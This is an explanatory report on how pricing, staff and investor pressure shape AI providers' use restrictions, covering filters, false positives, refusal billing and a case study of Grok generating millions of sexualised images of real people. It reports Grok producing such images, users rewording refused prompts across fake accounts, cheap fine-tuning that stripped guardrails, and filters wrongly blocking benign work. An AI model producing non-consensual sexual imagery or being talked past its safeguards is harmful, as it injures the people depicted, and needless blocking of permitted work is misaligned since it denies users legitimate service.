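# How pricing, employees and investors affect AI providers' willingness to restrict risky uses

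## How AI providers charge, how they restrict uses, and who can press them

Anthropic, an American company, sells the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult technical work. The model could help someone mount a wide-reaching cyberattack or build a biological weapon, so automatic filters redirect many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. The filters also catch questions from legitimate researchers, and Anthropic invites these customers to apply for adjusted filters on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

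A researcher who keeps getting weaker answers because of a restriction may take the work, and the money, to a competitor. Most restrictions cost AI companies some revenue in this way. Their willingness to accept the loss may depend partly on how they charge, since blocking a request affects income differently for a company that sells monthly subscriptions than for one that sells by the unit. It may also depend on pressure from employees who object to a use, and from investors who object to it or want the revenue.

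An AI provider is a company that sells access to AI models or to the cloud services that run them. A use restriction is any rule, technical block, contract term or refusal to sell that a provider uses to limit what customers may do.

### Kinds of restriction, from weakest to strongest

The weakest restriction is the usage policy, a published list of forbidden uses that customers accept as a condition of service. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic listed 69 of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates 6. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven explicitly banned weapons-related content. To enforce a usage policy, a provider must show that the customer agreed to it, learn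 of the breach, and be willing to act.

Developers who release their models for anyone to download often can't police individual users, yet their policies contained slightly more prohibitions on average than those of developers who keep their models on their own servers (24.5 against 20). One of several explanations Klyman offers is that developers lose little by adding a ban nobody can enforce.

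A safeguard is a technical measure that enforces a rule, either by training the model to refuse prohibited requests or by using a separate filter to check inputs and outputs. The provider needs to keep control of the model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Customisation can remove them even when the model stays on the provider's servers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, cites an experiment in which less than a dollar of customisation, bought from OpenAI, produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails.

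A safeguard also has to distinguish bad requests from good ones, and sometimes nothing in the text separates them, as when a phishing email reads exactly like an ordinary one. Blocking a legitimate request is called a false positive. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The paper calls the general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", meaning that a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. Filters have since improved, but the problem remains, and Anthropic has had to rework the biology safeguards on an earlier Fable model to reduce false positives.

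An account ban removes the customer altogether. To enforce bans, a provider must keep and examine enough of each customer's traffic to notice misuse, and must recognise banned customers who return under another name. This monitoring can put buyers off, because some businesses require suppliers to keep none of their data. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For customers who can't accept that, it is preparing a system that monitors data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

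Verified access puts the burden on customers, who must prove who they are before they get a sensitive capability. It is modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks run. Anderljung and Hazell suggest screening users against lists of known scammers or the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. Anthropic runs two verified-access programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Somebody has to check the applications, and the checks are only as good as the evidence that applicants can supply. But customers who pass face fewer false positives than they would under a general filter.

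A provider can also refuse to sell to a whole class of buyers, such as companies from a particular country or industry. It then loses harmless customers as well as harmful ones, and it has to know who is behind each account, including those that subsidiaries and resellers open.

A provider can also negotiate contract terms with a single large customer. Both sides have lawyers and both sign, so neither can later deny having agreed. But a negotiated term can loosen the usage policy as easily as tighten it. A weapons manufacturer that the published policy appears to exclude may have a custom contract that permits it to use the model. Klyman points out that such contracts aren't public, so regulators can misread what a provider allows. Government buyers may ask to replace the provider's own limits with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets them use a model for anything the law permits. To enforce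 a negotiated limit, a provider needs some view of what the customer is doing, which it may not have on the customer's private or classified network. It must also be willing to confront a customer that pays it a great deal.

This ranking is loose. A contract term that nobody checks restrains a customer less than a decent filter does.

### Why written terms alone are weak

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce most of what AI companies write into their terms. A developer normally enforces the licence for a downloadable model by threatening to withdraw permission to use copyrighted material. But copyright probably doesn't protect the numbers that make up a trained model or most of the text it produces, so there may be no permission to withdraw. A contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it binds only the person who agreed to it, so it wouldn't bind a stranger who picks up output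 that a user posted online.

US copyright law can also override a contract claim that amounts to control over copying. Henderson and Lemley think rules against harmful uses are more likely to survive this challenge than rules against building a competing model, because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than a monopoly on text. They also expect AI companies to hesitate before suing, because many trained their models on other people's websites, possibly in breach of those sites' terms, and a ruling that enforces strict terms could be used against them.

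As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone beyond suspending accounts and asked a court for damages or an injunction. In July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, for allegedly using its chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output, while CNN's Maruf calls it one of the first by a technology company against users who make explicit content with AI. According to xAI's complaint, Grok refused Harwood's prompts and he kept rewording them, using several accounts under false names. xAI also disclosed that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts. The suit is weak evidence that terms deter anyone, because police had already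 arrested Harwood by the time xAI sued, and xAI was itself defending claims that it, and not its users, should be held responsible for what Grok makes.

A month later xAI lost on a more basic point. A federal judge in San Jose, Beth Labson Freeman, ruled that Austin Skaggs, who had used Grok repeatedly since 2025, had never agreed to its terms of service. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* reports that the notice was in grey type at the bottom of a black sign-up screen, well away from the buttons. The dispute was about where Skaggs could bring a privacy claim, not about misuse, but a provider that relies on the same faint notice for its list of forbidden uses has the same weakness. Other courts have enforced similar xAI clauses, in some cases because the users admitted having seen them. A compulsory checkbox would have avoided the argument, but some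 businesses resist checkboxes for fear of losing customers at the last step, so even getting users to agree to the rules can reduce sales.

Users who do look for the rules may struggle to find the right ones. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini. Developers building on Gemini face one set of terms for its interface, another for Google's interfaces generally, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Cloud companies that resell other companies' models complicate this further, and Klyman found little evidence that they enforce each model developer's policy.

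One reason providers write usage terms is to limit their liability. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit (2026) examined six generative AI services and found that all of them disclaim any assurance about quality or suitability, even for paying customers, and leave users liable for the outputs. A usage policy can therefore be worth having even if the provider never enforces it, so a long list of prohibitions is poor evidence that the provider is willing to turn business away. The terms do have some influence on corporate customers, whose lawyers dislike risk. Klyman thinks some developers may publish models without a usage policy because a client's legal team might otherwise recommend a rival model with fewer rules.

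### How providers charge

Individuals mostly pay a fixed subscription fee, however much they use the service within their plan's limits. Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026) listed ChatGPT's Go plan at $8 a month in September, Plus at $20, and Pro at $100 or $200. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, which predates the company's Ultra plan, lists Pro at $20 a month and Max at $100 or $200. Businesses often buy subscriptions too, priced per employee.

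Software developers, and companies that build AI into their own products, usually pay for each unit they use, which is called consumption-based pricing. For text, the unit is the token, a short word or a fragment of a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model writes back. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer would cost 16 cents. According to *AI pricing models*, a guide by the payments company Stripe, consumption-based charges follow the provider's costs but make bills hard to predict, while flat fees are predictable but can hide heavy users on whom the provider loses money.

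Running a model costs far more than running ordinary software, so a provider that charges a flat fee risks losing money. In IT Brew's *Are subscription pricing models the answer to AI providers’ issues?*, Tomás Hernando Kofman, who runs the AI infrastructure company Not Diamond, warned that such a seller "might end up underwater". The large providers have responded by adding caps or metered charges to a fixed fee. Anthropic gives Max subscribers five times Pro's weekly allowance and Ultra subscribers ten times, and Pro subscribers who want Fable must buy usage credits. Its large corporate customers pay for both seats and usage; ratemypricing, a site that analyses price pages, lists the self-service version at $20 a seat plus the per-token rates. The biggest customers can get better terms by committing in advance to spend a given amount.

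OpenAI has moved the same way. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it would halve the usage on its $200 plan and added a $500 plan. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that from December the Plus, Pro and Business plans draw on a single allowance for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI measures this allowance in tokens instead of messages and exempts quick chat. Heavy subscribers in late 2026 are therefore much closer to metered customers than the word "subscription" suggests.

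Advertising pays for users who spend little or nothing. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it would test ads in the United States on the free tier and the Go plan, and keep its more expensive plans ad-free. Advertising income tends to grow with the time people spend in the product, so a restriction that shortens conversations can reduce revenue even from users who pay nothing.

Large organisations negotiate prices and terms with AI providers. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists no standard price for its Enterprise plan and offers volume discounts and, for some customers, custom legal terms. Government contract negotiations go further, because the agency and the provider may settle the price and the permitted uses in the same talks. A refusal on either can then end the whole deal.

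### What employees and investors can do

Employees can start by objecting through petitions, open letters and awkward questions at staff meetings. These do the company no direct harm, so they work mainly when managers fear what might follow. Staff can refuse to work on a project, which hurts the company most where few people have the skill to replace them. They can pass documents to journalists or regulators, though they risk dismissal and a lawsuit. Because negotiated contracts are secret, such disclosures are sometimes the only way outsiders learn what a provider has agreed to. Employees can also resign, ideally together, but each resignation leaves one fewer objector inside the company, and those who leave may lose some unvested shares.

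Forming a union gives staff a permanent organisation and some protection against retaliation. In the United States, however, employers have a duty to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but normally not over their choice of customers. Not all employees favour restrictions either, since many hold shares in the company and gain when sales rise.

Investors' options depend on whether the company's shares trade on a stock exchange. A private company that needs money has to persuade particular backers, and each can withhold funding or attach conditions, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or regular access to the accounts. Backers make these demands in private, and outsiders rarely learn what they were. Backers usually can't sell their shares quickly. Some also have a business interest in selling the company's models. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in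 Anthropic and sell access to Claude through their clouds.

Someone who buys shares on an exchange usually pays another shareholder, not the company, so selling them later takes no cash out of the business. A sale moves the share price only if many other holders also sell. Public shareholders do have legal rights that they don't need to negotiate. They can vote on directors and file shareholder proposals, which are requests put to a vote at the annual meeting that usually don't bind the board. Large funds can also meet privately with management, which may achieve more than voting. Dual-class shares weaken all these forms of influence by giving some holders, usually founders, a larger share of the votes than of the company's equity. The founders' shares at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent, carry ten votes each.

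Some AI companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives directors a defence when they turn down revenue, but it doesn't require them to turn any down.

### Four questions for each case

Companies seldom admit that pressure influenced their decisions, and people who applied pressure like to claim that it worked. The same four questions therefore apply to every case: what changed, who asked for a change, whether they asked for that change in particular, and whether they asked before the company decided on it. The first question matters because a new sentence in a usage policy may not change what customers can do. Henderson and Lemley found that models gave medical, financial and legal advice even though their providers' terms said they should not be used for it.

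A new law, a court order, a scandal in the press, a shortage of computing power, or a bigger customer on the other side might also explain a provider's decision. The case that pressure caused it is stronger when the company gave up revenue soon after a specific demand and nothing else compelled it to.

Providers can rewrite their usage policies whenever they like. Klyman notes that in January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted its policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses to allow partnerships with armed forces.

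## What a restriction costs under subscription and consumption-based pricing

A company that cares only about profit drops a ban when the ban costs more than it saves. On the same logic, it should restrict a use when

H > L + F + M

with each term in dollars per month.

H is the expected cost that the restriction saves the provider by preventing harm that would lead to lawsuits, fines, new regulation or a damaged reputation. If a restriction lowers the monthly chance of a $25 million incident by 0.1 percentage points, H is $25,000 a month. L is the contribution margin (what customers pay minus the cost of serving them) that the provider loses by removing misusers. F is the margin it loses when false positives cause legitimate customers to leave or buy less. M is the cost of monitoring, including running the filters and paying people to review what the filters flag.

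H excludes any harm that never affects the provider. If a scammer uses a model to rob pensioners of $1 million and nobody traces the emails to the model, H is zero. The liability disclaimers that Pandit found in all six services also lower H, to the extent that courts uphold them. Employees can raise H. If engineers would resign over a contract, H includes the cost of replacing them, which the provider would avoid by refusing to sign. Investors who fear a scandal also raise H, while those who want growth give managers a reason to worry more about L and F.

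### One subscriber and one metered account

The customers and dollar amounts in the examples that follow are illustrative, except where a provider's published price appears.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $35 of computing costs the provider $15 a month. L is therefore minus $15, and removing the account raises profit even if the subscriber has never done any harm. If a company with a metered account spends $50,000 a month and half of that is margin, removing it costs the provider $25,000 a month. On profit alone, the provider should keep this customer unless the expected harm is larger, which would take roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $25 million incident each month.

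The same contrast holds for single requests. The request priced earlier, with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer, costs a metered customer of Claude Fable 5.2 16 cents. If it costs Anthropic 8 cents to run, blocking it without charge loses Anthropic 8 cents of margin. Blocking the same request from a subscriber, who has already paid, saves Anthropic 8 cents. This difference alone doesn't show that subscriptions favour restraint.

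That holds for heavy users but not for many others. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $5 of computing leaves the provider $15, and someone who asks a handful of dangerous questions about pathogens could easily be one of these customers. Under a flat fee, removing a person who runs automated fraud all day costs the provider little, because that person is expensive to serve. Metered customers can also be unprofitable, for instance when a provider sells tokens below cost to win business from a rival. L depends on the margin on the particular customer, and the pricing model is only a rough guide to that margin.

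### Pricing the false positives

Wrongly flagging customers matters most when misuse is rare, because they can then far outnumber the misusers caught. Suppose a provider has a million subscribers, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) are misusers, and its filter catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The filter flags 900 misusers and 9,990 other subscribers, so about eleven out of every twelve flagged customers have done nothing wrong.

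Suppose an ordinary subscriber pays $20 and costs $10 to serve, while a misuser costs $35. The provider uses a filter that costs 5 cents per subscriber to run, and bans the misusers it catches. It also blocks some requests from ordinary subscribers without banning them, and a fifth of the subscribers affected cancel.

| Item | Working | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers removed (L) | 900 × −$15 | −$13,500 |
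| Innocent subscribers who cancel (F) | 1,998 × $10 | $19,980 |
| Monitoring (M) | 1,000,000 × $0.05 | $50,000 |
| Total | | $56,480 |

Although every misuser in this example loses the provider money, the restriction still costs $56,480 a month. If the provider banned everyone the filter flagged, F would rise to $99,900 a month. Paying reviewers $2 per flag to check the flags before any ban would cost about $22,000 and would quickly pay for itself if they caught most of the mistaken flags.

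If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a provider's legitimate business and a fifth of that business leaves, the provider loses 0.2% of its legitimate margin, whether customers pay by subscription or by usage. But the loss is less predictable when it comes from a few large accounts. A provider with 500 metered customers might wrongly flag five and lose one, which could be its largest.

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test of Claude Fable 5 that Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, ran before the model's launch. Filters triggered a fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's index. The tasks weren't attacks, so these look like false positives. However, a benchmark isn't a sample of ordinary customers' requests, and Anthropic has since changed its filters. Evaluators who used the model through its API got a refusal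 unless they had set up a fallback, and could score the task as a failure. A broad filter can therefore lower a provider's published test scores as well as lose it customers.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards on Fable models affect legitimate users. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and says the models are not recommended for professional biology research or drug development for now. It also warns people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. The filters check files, search results and the model's stored memory as well as the user's message, so text the customer never typed can trigger a block.

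Falling back to a weaker model makes these mistakes less expensive for the provider. A biologist whose question triggers the filter may get an answer from Opus 5, and Anthropic charges Opus rates for it. Some customers who would leave after a refusal will accept a weaker answer, so the provider keeps part of the revenue.

### Why subscriptions don't reliably favour restraint

Under a flat fee, blocking requests lowers the month's computing bill, but that bill doesn't include the revenue lost if refusals lead subscribers to cancel. If a subscriber who brings in $10 a month cancels but would otherwise have stayed another year, the provider loses $120. At 8 cents saved per blocked request, blocking loses money if it causes more than one such cancellation per 1,500 blocked requests.

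People also tend to renew services they use a lot. A provider may therefore resist a restriction that makes its product less absorbing, even though every extra hour of use adds to its computing bill. This incentive is stronger on plans with advertising. Some restrictions can increase subscriptions, as when xAI responded to an outcry over Grok's images by limiting image generation to paying users.

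A usage cap gives a provider less reason to want heavy users to leave. If the cap stops a $20 subscriber at $25 of computing, the provider can lose at most $5 a month on that person. A subscriber who always reaches the cap will use the allowance left by a refusal on other requests, so the refusal saves no computing. A subscriber who buys extra credits beyond the cap pays for each additional request by usage, like a customer on consumption-based pricing.

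Prepayment makes consumption-based pricing more like a subscription, because the provider is paid before it handles any requests. Most organisations that use Claude through its API buy credits in advance, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Google puts new users of its Gemini API on a prepaid plan by default. Their unused credits expire after 12 months, and Google normally doesn't refund them. If Google blocks a request without charging for it, the customer can spend the credit on another request, so Google loses nothing immediately. If the customer leaves instead, Google keeps the money and saves the cost of computing. Google loses revenue only later, if the customer decides not to buy more credits. Large customers who commit to a year's spending in advance face that decision later still.

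A single dominant customer affects the cost of a restriction more than any of the factors above. Suppose a provider earns $10 million a month, and a fifth of that comes from one customer at a 50% margin. A restriction that blocks 5% of that customer's use directly costs the provider $50,000 a month in margin. But if the customer threatens to take all its business elsewhere, $1 million of monthly margin is at stake. Even if the provider sees only a 10% chance that the customer will leave, the expected loss is $100,000 a month, twice the direct cost. It doesn't matter much whether the customer pays by the token or buys 100,000 seats at $20 a month each.

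### What a meter records

The usage data a provider collects for consumption-based billing is of limited help in enforcing restrictions, because it doesn't show what customers use the model for. It records which model a customer called, when, and how many tokens went in and came out. A hospital summarising patient notes overnight and a gang writing phishing emails could receive identical bills.

A sudden jump in volume may mean that someone has stolen the customer's password, or that a competitor is collecting answers in bulk to train its own model. Subscription providers can see these jumps too, since they count tokens to enforce their caps. To learn what a customer is using the model for, a provider has to examine the content, which it can't always see. Microsoft had to judge how the Israeli military was using its cloud with only a limited view of its content.

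### Who pays for a refused request

A provider that charges by usage may lose little or no money by blocking a request if it also charges for refusals. Companies differ on whether they charge for refusals, and Anthropic has changed its rule. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers paid nothing for a refusal that arrived before the model had written anything, and the refusal didn't count against their rate limits.

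Under Anthropic's current rules, such a refusal counts against the limits. Anthropic bills customers for refusals over biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to make the model reveal its internal reasoning, but not for refusals over cybersecurity or other general harms. If the filter interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model had already written, regardless of the subject.

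At Fable 5.2's rates, a biology request with 10,000 tokens of documents would cost the customer 8 cents if the filter stopped it before any output, while a cybersecurity request of the same size would cost nothing. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who tried 10,000 rewordings of that biology request would pay $800. Anthropic also says the billed categories are the ones where it measured few false positives as of September 2026, so few customers should be charged for legitimate requests that were blocked by mistake.

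xAI takes a harder line. Its pricing page, last updated in October 2026, says it still charges for generating a request that its system judges to break the usage guidelines. If the system catches the request beforehand in xAI's Responses interface, the customer pays a 5-cent violation fee. At the page's prices for Grok 4.7, a short request of 1,000 tokens with a 500-token answer costs half a cent. So xAI takes ten times as much revenue for refusing this request as for answering it. That hardly makes refusals a business, since a customer who kept paying the fee for innocent requests would soon leave, but it does reverse the usual assumption about metered pricing.

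Cloud companies also sell filters that customers set up themselves. When a filter blocks a prompt on Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon charges for the check but not for running the model. Amazon therefore earns some revenue from the restriction, and the customer decides what the filter blocks.

A promise not to charge for failed requests doesn't necessarily cover refusals. Google, for example, doesn't charge for Gemini requests that fail with a 400 error (a faulty request) or a 500 error (a server fault). But a refusal doesn't have to produce an error, and Anthropic returns its refusals as successful responses.

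### What economic models add

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) studies the related choice of how much offensive content to remove from a social media platform funded by advertising or by subscriptions.

Their model places users evenly on a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). A user at point x gains αx from posting, so the most extreme users get the most out of it. The user also gains a fixed amount v from reading, minus a penalty for every post more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a threshold y and deletes everything above it, and the people who would have posted that content don't join. If everyone between x and y is on the platform, the user's total benefit is

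U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

and the user joins if this is at least as large as any fee. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform chooses a fee and maximises the fee times the number of people who pay it.

In one of the paper's illustrations, v = 0.25 and α = 0.2. If an advertising platform deletes nothing, extreme posts put off the mildest users and only about 47% of people join. Its best policy is to delete every post more extreme than √(2v), or about 0.71. It then loses the most extreme 29% of people, but the other 71% join. Moderation is profitable here even without pressure from regulators or lawsuits.

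The subscription platform does best by deleting everything above √(2v/3), about 0.41, and charging a fee of 2v/3, about 0.17. This limit is much stricter because the platform's mildest users have to like the site enough to pay for it.

But the subscription platform is also more likely than the advertising platform to delete nothing. When people care a lot about posting (a high α), it can do better by charging a high fee to extreme users, who mind each other's posts less. When v is 0.25, the advertising platform moderates if α is below 0.71, while the subscription platform moderates only if α is below about 0.32. Subscriptions therefore push platforms towards either strict moderation or none, rather than towards restraint in general.

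Liu and colleagues also found that, ignoring development costs, a subscription platform always gains from a more accurate filter. An advertising platform sometimes prefers an inaccurate one, because the posts it misses keep extreme users on the site, where they add to the audience for ads. Part of the proof relies on numerical checks. To test their main result, they hired online workers to grade the written policies of 103 platforms. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. The advertising platforms tended to have less restrictive policies. These findings fit the theory, but the grades cover only written policies.

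The harm falls on different people when the product is an AI model. Offensive posts on a social network drive away other users, so removing the posts brings in revenue. A phishing email written with a chatbot goes to a stranger, and the chatbot's other subscribers never see it, so the provider has much less to gain from restricting such uses voluntarily. Grok is closer to the social network case because its images can appear in public on X. The economic model of social networks also leaves out metered pricing, rival platforms and the cost of serving each user, such as a subscriber who pays $20 but costs $35 to serve. Its point about accuracy applies best to AI providers, because customers they wrongly block can also stop paying.

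A newer paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), models an AI provider under both kinds of pricing. The provider sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice, and only the agencies bear the cost of these accidents. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. It has a reason to invest in safety because an agency will pay more for a safer chatbot.

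Under token pricing, the provider adds a markup to every token. Under what Tsoy calls subscription pricing, it charges for computing at cost and adds a lump sum. The provider earns more under subscription pricing, and it invests more in safety because it keeps more of the value that safety creates. A markup on tokens raises the agency's cost of serving each additional traveller, which weakens the agency against its rivals, so the agency loses more than a dollar of profit for every dollar the provider gains. A lump sum transfers the money without this side effect. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and equal bargaining power, the provider captures 50 cents of each dollar the chatbot is worth to an agency under the lump sum and about 43 cents under the markup.

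This is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that subscriptions help safety, but it leaves most questions about restrictions open. The model's "subscription" resembles a large company's contract with a fixed charge plus usage fees, not ChatGPT Plus. Safety in the model means extra training that improves the product for the buyer, so the provider never has to turn anyone away. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the reason Anthropic gives for its broadest filters.

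### Rivals and reputation

If one provider refuses a customer, another may serve them, in which case the first loses the margin and the misuse happens anyway. A manager can use this argument against almost any restriction. It is strongest where a rival sells an equally good model with looser rules, or where the customer can download a suitable model and run it without supervision. It is weaker where the refusing provider is well ahead of the others, because the misuser has to use a less capable tool. It is also weaker where the customer is a company that has built its own product around the provider's model, because switching can be expensive.

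The argument conflates two reasons for restricting a use, preventing harm and reducing H. When a misuser moves to a competitor, the restriction fails to prevent the harm but still reduces H, because the competitor now faces the lawsuit and the headlines. A provider that thinks only of its own exposure may therefore keep a restriction that protects nobody, while one that wants to prevent harm may have to lobby for a law that also binds its rivals.

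The usual reply is that restrictions can also win customers, since a bank or a hospital may prefer a supplier known for being careful. Both economic models give this some support. In one, moderation raises an advertising platform's audience from 47% of people to 71%. In the other, business customers pay more for a safer chatbot. Tsoy also argues that competition between AI providers would lower their fees without lowering their investment in safety, as long as customers find it hard to switch. If switching were free, competition would eliminate all the providers' profit.

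In each of these cases, though, the customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A travel agency benefits directly from a chatbot that doesn't give bad legal advice, but it gets nothing comparable from its supplier's refusal to work on weapons or surveillance, except perhaps the comfort of dealing with a company it approves of. When Anthropic limited who may buy Claude, it lost the excluded buyers' money without knowing whether approval of the policy would bring in new business.

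Offsetting the loss wouldn't always take much new business. In the example with a million subscribers, the restriction cost $56,480 a month. Covering that would take 5,648 extra subscribers at $10 of margin each, or less than 0.6% of the customer base. A provider can count the people who cancel after a refusal, but it can't easily tell which new customers came because of a rule that will never affect them. Managers who rely on the available figures will therefore tend to underestimate how much business a restriction brings in.

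## Grok's subscription requirement for image generation

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image generation on X, the social network it owned, to paying subscribers, a restriction that could increase sales rather than reduce them. X users had made millions of sexualised pictures with Grok, many showing real women who hadn't agreed to it. On 14 January xAI announced a ban on using Grok to undress real people in pictures, which applied to subscribers too.

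### How many images Grok made

xAI launched a "spicy mode" for adult images in August 2025, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit. In December xAI let X users edit pictures through Grok, at first free with daily limits. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered photo publicly in the same thread. Until then, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out, an abuser needed one tool to make the image and another place to publish it.

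Use of Grok's image generator jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Times analysed 525,000 of the images, posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed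 12,995 of them as sexualised. That implies about 3 million in total. The Center's count is higher partly because it included men and children. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, made a third count by watching Grok's account for 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) puts her figure at about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The Times estimate is equivalent to about 8,300 an hour and the Center's to about 11,400, so the three agree to within a factor of two despite their different definitions. Oh, the Times and the Center could not check whether the people shown had consented.

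### What xAI restricted

On 9 January Grok began telling free users on X that they needed a subscription, which cost $8 a month in the United States, to generate or edit images. But Grok's separate app still made images for free, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026). The same day, Belanger's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* (2026) reported that free accounts could still alter pictures on X with the site's own edit button.

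xAI's argument for the requirement was that it added a layer of protection, since people who pay are harder to mistake for anonymous strangers and X can act against them. Critics saw a company charging for abuse. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, whose own photos users had altered, called it "a money grab". Both remarks appear in Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

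Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the two rules in the announcement of 14 January. The first was that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. The second was that X would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. That included Britain, where X said it was complying with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes.

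Both rules left the separate app and Grok's website open. Conger and colleagues report that on X itself, Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot cites tests by The Verge, a technology news site, in which testers could still use free accounts in Britain to undress real women in photos. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

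### What the subscription requirement achieved

A paywall can reduce misuse by shutting out people who won't pay. Grok's probably reduced the number of images a great deal. AI Forensics found that verified users, most of whom pay, made 22% of Grok's images on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues also report a significant drop after 8 January, the date of the change in US time.

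The kind of image changed as well, and the paywall is a less convincing explanation for this. In AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. The paywall could have caused that drop only if nearly everyone who wanted such images was a free user, but St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. AI Forensics interprets the drop as a sign of new safeguards. Its second sample was taken around the time of the 14 January announcement, so xAI had probably begun tightening its filters before announcing the change.

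Requiring users' payment details seems to have deterred fewer people than xAI's argument implies. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily use false details and temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender only helps after the image exists. The 22% figure also shows that verified accounts had produced a good deal of the activity all along.

Better evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues, who studied Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March, when both restrictions were in place. They sampled 2 million public conversations and kept the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. That is 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 cases in which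 users said the picture showed themselves. The rate did not decline over the five weeks, and it passed 6% on one day.

This 3% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of half, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Only 5% of their confirmed cases involved a specific request for swimwear, while 54% involved a request for a sexualised change of outfit, such as a bunny suit or a maid's costume. This is consistent with a filter that detects bikinis better than it detects the purpose of a request.

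It also shows that the 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and that 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth. If the subscription rule was working, X had payment details for all nine. X may have suspended some of these accounts, but repeat requesters made up a substantial share of the cases throughout the study.

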